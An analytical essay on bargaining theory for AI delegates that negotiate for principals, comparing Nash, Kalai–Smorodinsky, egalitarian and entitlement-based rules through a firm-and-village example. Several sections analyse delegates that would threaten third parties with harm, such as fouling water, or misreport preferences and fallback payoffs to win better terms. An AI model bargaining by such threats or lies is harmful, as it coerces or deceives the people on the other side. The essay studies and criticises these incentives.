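# Replacing threat points with fairness norms in the bargaining of AI delegates

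## What is a threat point, and why would an AI delegate bargain from it?

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates, and can conclude agreements, on behalf of a principal, which is the person, firm or state it works for. Bargaining theory, a part of game theory that took its modern form in the early 1950s, gives a fairly definite prediction of the terms two capable delegates would settle on. Those terms depend heavily on what would happen if the talks failed. A party gets better terms if it would lose little by walking away, and better terms still if it can also make failure painful for the other side.

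Economists and philosophers have proposed other ways to settle terms. Some divide the gains by a different formula, some measure them from a different starting point, some give no weight to threats, and some choose the terms behind a veil of ignorance, as if nobody knew which party they would be. Few of these writers had AI in mind. But whoever builds an AI delegate has to design a way for it to decide what to ask for and when to accept, which human negotiators leave to habit or conscience.

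### The bargaining problem

Suppose a firm wants to build on a village's land. If the two agree, the project is worth 100 units. Assume free transfers, meaning that they can pay each other any amount and a unit of money is worth the same to both, so only the total and its division matter. If they don't agree, the firm can build elsewhere and make 40, and the village can keep farming the land and make 10. These fallbacks, written (40, 10), are the disagreement point, from which a bargaining formula measures each side's gain. They total 50, so a deal adds another 50, called the surplus.

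Any division of the full 100 lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Any division that gives the firm between 40 and 90 is also better for both parties than no deal. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, that the older view in economics was that theory could not narrow this 50-unit range any further, and that the outcome within it depended on who bargained better.

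Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave a definite answer for an idealized case. Two highly rational people, equally good at bargaining, know each other's preferences completely. Each has a utility scale built from choices between gambles (Nash's illustration is a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac), and such a scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes

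(x − d₁) × (y − d₂)

where x and y are what the two parties get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without one. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- Scale invariance: it makes no difference which zero and unit anyone uses for utility.
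- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the agreements that the parties would not have chosen drop out, their choice stays the same.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that no deal is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would then have a product larger than 1. The set of agreements therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties, with one side on the line where the utilities sum to 2. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1, 1) from that square. Independence then requires the same choice from the smaller set of agreements that are actually available.

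For the firm and the village, an equal split of 50 each gives a product of gains over their fallbacks of 10 × 40, or 400. A split of 60 to 40 gives 600, and the product peaks at 625 when the firm gets 65 and the village 35. With free transfers, the split that maximizes the product gives each side its fallback plus half the surplus, here 25, so the village gets less only because its fallback is smaller.

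Independence is the most disputed condition. The economist Eric van Damme, speaking at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, called it harder to defend than the others. He also described a way to reach the Nash solution without using any of the conditions. The two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that the talks collapse for good. Each side then accepts any offer at least as good as refusing and running that risk. As the chance of collapse shrinks, the agreed terms approach the Nash solution. Someone who would fare badly after a collapse has more to lose by refusing, and so settles for less. This bears on delegates because two self-interested bargainers would end up at 65 to 35 even though neither cares about fairness.

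*Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the stronger position a "threat advantage" and illustrates it with an example from a 1954 lecture by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Two men, Luke and Matthew, compete for a limited resource. Open conflict is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Three of the best-known bargaining solutions all give Matthew the larger share.

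### How a threat changes the deal

So far the firm can leave, but it can't do any damage. Nash likewise assumed in 1950 that neither person can affect the other's welfare without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) dropped that assumption and let the parties threaten each other.

The later model has two stages. First, each side commits itself to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. Then the two sides bargain and divide the gains by the Nash solution. Their disagreement point is the result of carrying out both threats. Each side knows what deal any disagreement point would lead to, so it picks the threat that moves the deal in its favor. A threat point is a disagreement point that at least one side has chosen or worsened to win better terms.

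Suppose the firm can commit to polluting the village's water supply if there is no deal. Polluting the water would make the firm lose 5 units, leaving it with 35, and the village lose 40, leaving it with −30. The village has no threat of its own.

| | Firm without a deal | Village without a deal | Surplus | Firm with a deal | Village with a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
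| Firm threatens harm | 35 | −30 | 95 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| Same threat, expected fine of 35 | 0 | −30 | 130 | 65 | 35 |

The firm gains 17.5 units, and nobody pollutes any water. The project is worth the same as before, and the surplus has nearly doubled only because the alternative has become worse. The firm gets half of that increase. The village is now paying partly to avoid a harm that the firm itself introduced.

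Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, set out the arithmetic in its simplest form, which they credit to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. With free transfers, let s be the most the two sides can make together and d the gap between their no-deal payoffs. The stronger side gets (s + d)/2 and the weaker side (s − d)/2. The split of s therefore depends only on the gap, which the threat widens from 40 − 10 = 30 to 35 − (−30) = 65. In general, a threat that lowers the threatener's no-deal payoff by c and the victim's by h raises the threatener's share by (h − c)/2, so it benefits the threatener whenever it would hurt the victim more.

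The firm therefore gains as much from sabotaging the village's fallback as from improving its own. If it finds a better site elsewhere and raises its own fallback by one unit, its share of the deal goes up by half a unit. Its share goes up by the same amount if it finds a way to lower the village's fallback by one unit.

When both sides can make threats, each tries to move the gap between their payoffs in its own favour, so in this part of the model one side's gain is the other's loss. The result can favour one player even when the game looks even. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, each player chooses between two actions. If player 1 takes the first, the payoffs are either 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, or −1 and −2, depending on player 2's choice. If player 1 takes the second, they are either −2 and −1 or 1 and 2. Every outcome has a mirror image, and neither player can guarantee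 more than 0 alone. But the first action puts player 1 one unit ahead whatever player 2 does, so player 1 gets 2 of the 3 available units and player 2 gets 1.

The other side might not believe the firm's threat, because once the talks had failed, the firm would rather have 40 than 35 and would have no reason to go ahead. In a passage that van Damme quoted at the seminar, Nash noted that carrying out a threat "will not be something A would want to do", and concluded that something must compel the threatener to do it. The model assumes that commitments bind. Human negotiators often have trouble making such commitments convincing. An AI delegate might have less trouble, since its principal could fix the threat in its instructions before the talks and then leave them unchanged, but this works only if the other side can verify it. Repeated dealings may also help. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A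 Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extended Nash's reasoning to parties who keep meeting and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats was much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

Penalties enter the same formula but have the opposite effect. If the firm expected a fine of 35 for fouling the water, carrying out the threat would cost it 40, the same as it would cost the village, and the deal would go back to 65 and 35. Kohlberg and Neyman make a similar calculation for an official whose approval a large group needs before it can produce anything. The power to refuse is worth about a quarter of the group's output, but only about a sixteenth if a groundless refusal carries an expected punishment equal to half of the lost output.

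The 82.5 is not specific to Nash's model, at least in the simple case of two parties with full information and free transfers. For that case, Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major solutions with variable threats give the same result. Which alternatives belong in the disagreement point is more open to dispute. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining among several parties, where a subgroup could break away. They treat what the subgroup could get by itself as a limit on acceptable terms, rather than subtracting it from the payoffs before dividing the gains, as Nash's formula would.

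### Why a loyal delegate reasons this way

A delegate doesn't have to be malicious to bargain from a threat point. Suppose the firm's delegate knows that the threat is available and bargains from (40, 10) anyway. Its principal gets 65 instead of 82.5, and the other 17.5 goes to the village without the principal's approval. If the firm's delegate does use the threat, the village's delegate serves its own principal best by accepting a payoff of 17.5, because refusing would leave the village with −30. For a delegate whose only standard is its principal's payoff, anything less than the best attainable deal is a loss, and the best attainable deal depends on the threat point.

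The argument depends on Nash's idealizations. A firm that will need other villages later may lose more in reputation than it gains from this one. A delegate that misjudges the village's resolve may have to carry out its threat, and the two sides would then have 5 units between them instead of the 50 that an ordinary breakdown would have left. A careful delegate would account for these risks, which make some threats unprofitable but give it no reason to forgo those that are still profitable.

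Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued over whether this is a problem. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, calls it "a terrible idea" to automatically adopt a solution that gives players an incentive to devise ever nastier threats. The post is criticizing Kalai and Kalai's solution, which gives the same 82.5 with two players. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to the post, was not convinced that there is any real problem. Kosoy attributes the discomfort to empathy and morality, and argues that empathy is already part of people's utility functions. Kosoy is right that empathy can already affect the bargain. If the firm's owners care about the village, fouling its water costs them more than 5, and a loyal delegate will take that into account. But the village's share then depends on how much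 the owners care, and an indifferent firm still gets 82.5.

Many advocates of AI delegates also want them to be loyal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, imagines a tireless personal advocate for everyone, and expects competition between providers to push these agents to serve their users faithfully. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining costs were low enough. Finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments make blunt rules instead. AI agents could bring those costs close to zero. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent faces a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another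 route.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives", able to negotiate cheaply on people's behalf. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but warn of new frictions such as congestion and treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

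Easier bargaining means more deals, and each of them may well leave both sides better off than no deal would. The village is better off with 17.5 than with −30. But easier bargaining doesn't settle whose power the terms reflect. Krier grants a version of this point for legal rights, whose starting allocation decides "who ends up richer", and offers two partial answers to the problem of unequal power. One is that the law would forbid agents to commit crimes, which would presumably rule out fouling the water. The other is that thousands of residents could form a bargaining coalition in an instant. Both would help the village. But a firm can lawfully make a village worse off in many ways, such as closing the only local employer, and firms can form coalitions too. If millions of loyal delegates bargain from threat points, millions of small prices will reflect differences in the power to hurt.

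A designer who dislikes the terms that threats produce could change the formula, the reference point, or what the delegate knows. Changing the formula departs least from Nash, since the delegate still measures gains from the threat point, (35, −30), and only divides them by a different rule. The usual candidates are the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains on a common scale, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. For the firm and the village, both still give 82.5 to 17.5, because with free transfers each side could gain at most the same 95 units, so equal gains and equal fractions both come to 47.5 each. These solutions can differ from Nash's only where payoffs can't be transferred freely. A designer could instead keep Nash's formula and change the reference point, the pair of payoffs from which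 the delegate measures gains. This pair need not be what would actually follow a breakdown. If the delegates ignore the threat and start from (40, 10), Nash's formula restores the 65 to 35 split. Finally, a designer could make the delegate choose terms without knowing whether it is acting for the firm or the village.

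## Does it help to change the formula and keep the threat point?

A designer who dislikes the 82.5 to 17.5 split might blame Nash's formula, since few people would think of multiplying two parties' gains as a way to be fair. Bargaining theory has had two well-known alternatives to the formula since the 1970s, and both keep the threat point.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the rule of equal fractions. Let a₁ be the highest payoff party 1 could get without leaving party 2 worse off than no deal, and let a₂ be the same for party 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement for which

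(x − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

with x, y, d₁ and d₂ as in Nash's formula. On a graph, it is the last available agreement on the straight line from the disagreement point to (a₁, a₂), the usually unreachable point where both sides have their best case at once.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules that keep the two gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the case where the ratio is one to one, so that

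x − d₁ = y − d₂

and both gains are as large as they can be.

For the firm and the village, all three formulas agree with or without the threat, because free transfers make each side's largest possible gain equal to the entire surplus. Without the threat, the best cases are 90 for the firm and 60 for the village, each 50 above the fallback, and the split is 65 to 35. With the threat, the firm's best case rises to 130, because it keeps all 100 and collects 30 from the village for leaving the water alone. The formulas can differ only if a unit that one party gives up isn't worth exactly a unit to the other, or if one party has nothing to pay with.

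### Why economists have called these rules fairer

The case for both rules starts from an objection to Nash's. Suppose two parties get nothing without a deal. They can agree on (0.75, 0.75), or let one of them have 1 and the other 0, or hold a lottery over these options. The Nash solution is 0.75 each. Then an option worth 1 to party 1 and 0.7 to party 2 becomes available. Whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can now get at least as much as before, so the change ought to help party 2. But the Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is 0.7 at the new option and 0.5625 at the old agreement, so it moves to the new option and party 2 drops to 0.7.

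Kalai and Smorodinsky ruled this out with a condition called individual monotonicity: if new agreements become possible and the other side's best case stays the same, a party must not end up with less. In the example, their solution gives both parties about 0.77. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the proof that no other rule combines this condition with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Scale invariance allows the utilities to be rescaled so that no deal is (0, 0) and each side's best case is 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives both sides the same amount, k. In a smaller problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and the lotteries over them, the two sides are in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency require (k, k). The actual problem adds agreements without changing either side's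 best case, so neither side may get less than k. Because (k, k) is efficient, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the solution must be (k, k).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up Nash's independence condition because it depends on each party's best case, which is often an agreement that nobody will sign. Suppose two parties can both have 1 and neither can have more, so the solution is (1, 1). Then someone thinks of an option that would give party 1 a payoff of 2 and party 2 nothing. Party 1's best case doubles, and the solution moves to about 1.33 for party 1 and 0.67 for party 2. A delegate can therefore gain by proposing options that its principal would love and the other side would hate. This is a form of leverage, even though no one is harmed if the talks fail.

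The egalitarian solution stays at (1, 1) in that case. It meets a stronger condition, that nobody ever loses when more agreements become possible. This is useful in practice for delegates that search for new options as they negotiate, because neither has a reason to hide an option it finds. Under Nash's rule, party 2's delegate in the first example would do better to hide the option worth (1, 0.7).

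The egalitarian rule violates scale invariance, because changing the unit in which one party's utility is expressed changes the outcome. It can also waste gains. If party 2 can never have more than 1, and party 1 could have 2 without making party 2 worse off, the egalitarian solution still gives each party 1.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) argue in *Maximin Relative Improvement* for using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in machine learning, where a single predictive model often has to serve several groups. They treat the groups as bargainers and a crude default, such as predicting the average for everyone, as the disagreement point. In survey data from North Dakota, a model that predicts income from age could improve on the default about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The egalitarian rule requires equal absolute improvements, so it would give white workers nearly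 all of their possible improvement and non-white workers little of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each group 57 percent of its possible improvement.

No group in this example can make the default worse for another. Giving each side an equal fraction of the possible gains looks fair when the starting point is neutral, but is much harder to defend when one side has made the other worse off and then counts the other's recovery as a gain. The philosopher David Gauthier, who built a theory of morality on a closely related formula, insisted on a starting point free of coercion for this kind of reason.

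### A case where the formulas disagree

Suppose two parties divide one pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first party's utility is its share, x, and the second party's is √(1 − x), the square root of its share. The second party is risk-averse, so it would rather have half the pie for certain than toss a coin for all of it.

The Nash solution maximizes x√(1 − x). The derivative is zero when 2(1 − x) = x, so the first party gets 2/3 of the pie. Each side's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both require x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives the first party about 0.618 of the pie.

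In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning for AI agents, Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes from the same case that Nash's rule punishes risk aversion and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects it. "Protects" is too strong, since the risk-averse party gets 0.382 of the pie and a risk-neutral one would get half. Kıbrıs reports that under both rules a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. Garrido-Merchán also attributes the difference between the rules to a lack of scale invariance in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But that rule is scale invariant, because doubling a party's utility doubles both its gain and its largest possible gain, so the fraction stays the same.

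Now suppose the first party threatens an action that would not reduce its own utility but would leave the second party with a utility of −0.5 if the talks failed. Let s be the second party's utility from the deal, so x = 1 − s².

- Nash: maximize (1 − s²)(s + 0.5). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3s² + s − 1 = 0, so s ≈ 0.434 and x ≈ 0.811.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: the first party still can't get more than the whole pie, so its largest gain is 1. The second party's best case is also still 1, but from −0.5 that is now a gain of 1.5. Equal fractions require 1 − s² = (s + 0.5)/1.5, so s ≈ 0.549 and x ≈ 0.699.
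- Egalitarian: equal gains require 1 − s² = s + 0.5, so s ≈ 0.366 and x ≈ 0.866.

| First party's share of the pie | No threat | With threat | Gain from threatening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.811 | 0.145 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.699 | 0.081 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.866 | 0.248 |

The egalitarian rule rewards the threat most. Its condition can also be written as x − y = d₁ − d₂, so the parties' final utilities differ by exactly as much as their no-deal utilities. A threat that creates a gap of 0.5 between the no-deal payoffs creates the same gap between the final ones. Because the second party's utility changes slowly with its share, it takes a large part of the pie to produce that gap.

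This ranking depends on the unit chosen for the second party's utility, as egalitarian results always do. If each of that party's units counted for a quarter as much, the egalitarian share would go from 0.221 to 0.330, a smaller rise than under Nash's rule.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule weakens the threat's effect because the victim's largest possible gain grows as its no-deal payoff falls, while the threatener can't get more than the whole pie. To receive an equal fraction of its largest possible gain, the second party now has to gain one and a half times as much as the first. The rule would similarly help the village if it had no money to pay the firm. The most the firm could get under the threat would then be 100 rather than 130, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give the firm about 73.6 and the village 26.4. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule would still give them 82.5 and 17.5.

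That is a real improvement for the village, and it would also deter some threats. If preparing the threat cost the firm 10 units before the talks began, the extra 17.5 it would gain under Nash's rule would justify the expense, but the extra 8.6 under Kalai–Smorodinsky would not. A threat that cost less than 8.6 would still be profitable. The protection also disappears if the village can borrow the money, and it would be odd to design a delegate that relies on victims being too poor to pay more.

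Equal gains don't have to reflect a concern for equality. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two parties who announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party can hold out or back down, and the penalty for backing down grows with the size of the retreat. If both hold out, they lose time and start again. Dutta concentrates on outcomes that the parties would never both want to renegotiate. As the penalties become extremely large, only one such outcome remains, and it is one of Kalai's fixed-ratio solutions. The parties' patience and penalties set the ratio. Two evenly matched parties would gain equally because neither could out-commit the other. An AI delegate whose instructions are hard to change might resemble these parties more than it resembles an arbitrator.

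### Comparing one party's utility with another's

To apply the egalitarian rule, a delegate must know how much a unit of its principal's utility is worth in units of the other side's. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule don't require this. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* gives the usual argument that if each party's unit and zero can change independently without affecting the outcome, the rule can't depend on comparing one person's utility with another's.

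Kıbrıs illustrates the problem with a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They bargain over a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the EU. The EU's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, and without a deal both get 0. All three rules select a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the EU's payoff describes the same preferences on a different scale, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay at 1/2. The egalitarian solution moves to 2/3, because the EU now appears to gain twice as much from every cut in the tariff and so needs a smaller cut to match the country's gain.

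The rule thus favors whichever side seems to gain less from the deal, and a principal who understood this would tell its delegate to understate its gains. In the pie example without a threat, if the second party convinced everyone that each unit of its utility counted for half as much, its share would rise from 38 percent of the pie to 61 percent. The common scale therefore has to come from a source other than the parties' own reports.

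Money is the obvious scale, since both sides can observe it. But a money scale treats a unit as worth the same to a rich firm and a poor village, and many people who want fairer delegates would object to that. It also doesn't help against threats. When money is both the scale and the means of payment, equal gains produce the same split as before, 82.5 and 17.5.

### An objection from rational choice

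Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule share a deeper defect. Under the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a coin toss between two options is worth their average, so a rational person never ranks the toss above both options. Peitler holds a group, or an arbitrator who decides for it, to the same standard. Yet if an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, both rules rank a coin toss above giving the item to either person outright.

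The formal argument compares a problem without lotteries to the same problem with them. Suppose each side can get as much as 1, but only if the other gets no more than 0.5. Without lotteries, Nash's rule accepts either (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (0.5, 0.5). With lotteries, both rules select (0.75, 0.75) instead. This violates Peitler's condition that an agreement that was best without lotteries must still be among the best with them. The egalitarian rule also violates it, by moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75).

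The condition has no effect where the parties could hold lotteries from the start, as Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed. In other settings, the dispute is over whether a fair chance has value in itself. Peitler thinks the coin toss appeals to people for other reasons: they like to see a fair procedure, they need a way to break ties, or they distrust the arbitrator. Someone who believes each side is owed an equal chance won't be persuaded, and will say the condition leaves out what matters. The condition is also a demand on a single decision-maker, or on a group that ought to act like one. Two delegates who sign a contract for principals with opposed interests have no obvious duty to act as a single rational agent.

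Peitler's replacement, relative utilitarianism, doesn't help the village. It expresses each side's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain and maximizes the sum. For the firm and the village, moving a unit from one to the other doesn't change that sum, so every split that both sides prefer to no deal scores the same. In the pie example, the first party would get 0.75 without the threat and about 0.889 with it, in both cases more than under any of the other three rules.

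### What if the delegates lie?

So far each delegate has known the other side's utility function, but in practice a delegate would often have to rely on what the other side reports. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) examined the incentive to misreport under Nash's rule. As *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) explains, the result covers two risk-averse parties who divide a single good. Everyone knows that both want more of the good, so the parties can lie only about their attitude to risk. Each party does best to claim as little risk aversion as possible, whatever the other side reports. Both therefore claim to be risk-neutral, and they split the good equally.

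In the pie example, the second party's delegate would report a utility of 1 − x instead of √(1 − x), which would raise its share from a third to a half. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same lie would raise its share from 0.382 to a half. The two formulas disagreed only because the parties had different attitudes to risk, and the lie conceals that difference.

The equal split depends on barring parties from claiming to enjoy risk, a restriction that Gómez removes. Without it, no single report is best against everything the other side might say, and many outcomes become possible. In Gómez's example, which uses the same utilities as the pie, the risk-averse party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half. The party that commits to its report first can choose the outcome within that range, because its report amounts to a threat to refuse any agreement that gives it less than a certain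 minimum. So even a delegate with no power to harm anyone could create a threat by stating its preferences first and refusing to revise them.

Delegates can also misreport their no-deal payoffs. If the village convinced the firm that the village would lose 20 units from fouled water rather than 40, the firm's share would fall from 82.5 to 72.5 and the village's would rise from 17.5 to 27.5. If the firm instead convinced the village that the firm would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, the firm's share would rise from 82.5 to 85. Under all three formulas, with free transfers, a party gains half a unit for each unit it adds to its apparent no-deal payoff. A designer who wants delegates to report these payoffs honestly would have to rely on verification or the delegates' training, because the formulas reward exaggeration.

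When the parties bargain over several goods and their tastes are private, they have much more to lie about, but the results are more orderly in one respect. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Suppose the two parties had equal budgets and bought what they wanted, according to their true tastes, at prices that clear the market, with neither able to buy more of a good than exists. Sobel proved that every allocation they could reach is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they can lie to the bargaining rule.

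*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extended the result to any number of parties who already own different goods, and to every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. Here too, market trade from the parties' actual holdings gives an equilibrium outcome of the lying game. If everyone reports a linear utility function, and everyone truly prefers having some of each good to having none of one, market trade gives the only equilibrium outcomes. Parties might settle on other reports and reach other outcomes, so the choice of formula can still matter. But skilled liars can reach the same deal under very different formulas, and that deal then depends on what each of them owned when the talks began.

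## Can a delegate bargain from what each side is entitled to?

Under every formula so far, the deal depends on the delegates' starting point, which could be what each side is entitled to. This starting point, called an entitlement baseline, leaves out advantages gained by coercion or wrongdoing. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and one of the earliest arguments about it concerned Braithwaite's two musicians.

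### Two musicians and a shared wall

In Braithwaite's lecture, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet, live in adjoining flats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their utilities on scales from 0 for each man's worst outcome to 1 for his best.

| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
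| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If they can't agree, both play, and Luke gets 0 while Matthew gets 1/9. A sensible agreement has exactly one of them playing on any evening, so they only have to settle Luke's share of the evenings, p. Compared with both playing, Luke gains (1 + p)/2 and Matthew gains (8 − 7p)/9. The product of these gains peaks at p = 1/14, so under the Nash solution Luke plays one evening in 14. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* give the same figure. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Luke plays 4 evenings in 11. Braithwaite preferred equal gains on a common scale, which he derived from the geometry of the game. On that scale, one unit of Matthew's utility is worth 1.2 units of Luke's, so Luke plays 17 evenings for every 26 that Matthew plays.

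Matthew has the advantage because each man can inflict the noise on the other, and Matthew minds it less. Neither man wants the noise, though. If Luke is already playing, Matthew does better to stay silent (2/9 instead of 1/9), and if Matthew is already playing, Luke does better to stay silent.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected this way of dividing things in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke plays violin sonatas. Matthew now loses nothing if the talks fail, so this method lets him play as often as he likes. Most people would think these changes irrelevant to who should have the evenings. Rawls concluded that dividing by threat advantage isn't a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, as in trial by combat. On this view, Braithwaite's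 analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

The right starting point isn't obvious. If the two men start from silence, where neither plays and the payoffs are (1/6, 0), Nash's formula gives Luke 13 evenings in 42, or 31 percent instead of 7 percent. But silence is the outcome Matthew likes least, and nobody has shown that Luke is entitled to it.

### Would the stronger side keep such a deal?

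One reply to Rawls is that Matthew has to agree too. Some philosophers, going back to Thomas Hobbes, treat morality as an arrangement that benefits everyone who takes part, and people who could do better outside an arrangement have little reason to keep it. The stronger side may not even need the weaker side's consent. Powell (1996) points out that much bargaining takes place between parties who can impose a settlement through legal, military or political power once they lose hope of agreeing on one.

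The strength of this reply depends on what the stronger side can do with its power. The firm can hurt the village by fouling its water, but it can't get the project that way. It would like 82.5, but it has no reason to abandon a deal that pays 65 when it could make only 40 elsewhere. If it could instead seize the land and net 70, no deal that paid it less would last. Matthew, the jazz drummer, is in this stronger position. Any schedule that gives Luke an evening to himself makes Matthew worse off than having no schedule, so the Hobbesian can be right that Matthew won't volunteer for a fairer result even if Rawls is right that the current one is unjust.

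### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to keep the idea that morality is a bargain for mutual advantage without allowing threats. The economists John Harsanyi and James Buchanan had started the bargaining elsewhere, Harsanyi from the threat point and Buchanan from what people would end up with if nobody cooperated. Gauthier rejected both starting points and excluded anything people gain by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that anyone who takes something from the common stock leave "enough, and as good" for others.

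More precisely, the proviso forbids people to worsen someone else's situation unless they must do so to avoid worsening their own. Gauthier tested for worsening by asking how the other person would have fared in their absence. A firm that pollutes the village's water leaves the village worse off than if the firm had never existed, so the delegates may not use that outcome as the starting point for bargaining. But the firm may keep the better fallback it gets from building elsewhere, because that leaves the village as it was.

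From this starting position, each party claims the most it could get without pushing the other below the start. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

(claim − settlement) / (claim − starting position)

Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, picks the agreement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. For the firm and the village without the threat, that is the same 65 to 35 split, where each concedes half of its possible gain. For two parties, the rule is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although the two can differ for three or more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The proviso therefore removes the threat's effect on the split, which changing the formula couldn't do.

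Gauthier defended the starting position partly by asking which bargains people would keep. He told a story about masters who spend a great deal on overseers and chains to keep their slaves working. Everyone would gain if the slaves agreed to go on working without coercion, since the masters would save the expense and the slaves would escape the beatings. But once the masters have sent the overseers away, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving them, because they agreed only to end the coercion, which has now stopped.

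The village would reason the same way about the extra 17.5 units it pays because of the threat. If it pays in yearly instalments and the firm loses the ability to pollute the water before they end, the village's best option is to stop paying the extra.

AI delegates could weaken this argument, because Gauthier was asking which bargains people would keep willingly. Krier suggests that agents could enforce small contracts through automated escrow, which holds a payment until the terms are met. If the village's money is already in escrow, the village can't refuse to pay once the danger has passed. The coerced bargain is then stable, so anyone who objects to it has to argue that it is unfair.

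### Buchanan's starting point, and what each baseline gives the village

Buchanan thought that bargaining had to begin from the distribution that power produces. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined people without laws who divide their effort between making things, taking other people's and guarding their own. When nobody can do better by changing this mix, Buchanan called the resulting holdings the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain by agreeing to stop raiding and guarding, and this agreement creates property rights. He argued that people whom an agreement leaves worse off than before will go back to raiding. He didn't say that the natural distribution was fair, and he accepted that the agreement might look much like slavery if some people were much stronger than others.

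The example of the firm and the village shows how far apart these starting points can be. Suppose the firm threatens to foul the water, as before, and that some years ago it also wrongfully diverted part of the village's stream to its other site. The firm could make 40 units at that site, 10 of which depend on the diverted water. The village's farms bring in 10 units, but would bring in 20 if they still had that water. Without the diversion, the fallbacks would be 30 for the firm and 20 for the village.

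| Starting point | Firm starts from | Village starts from | Firm gets | Village gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat point (Harsanyi) | 35 | −30 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| What would really follow a breakdown (Buchanan) | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| No gains from worsening others (Gauthier) | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |

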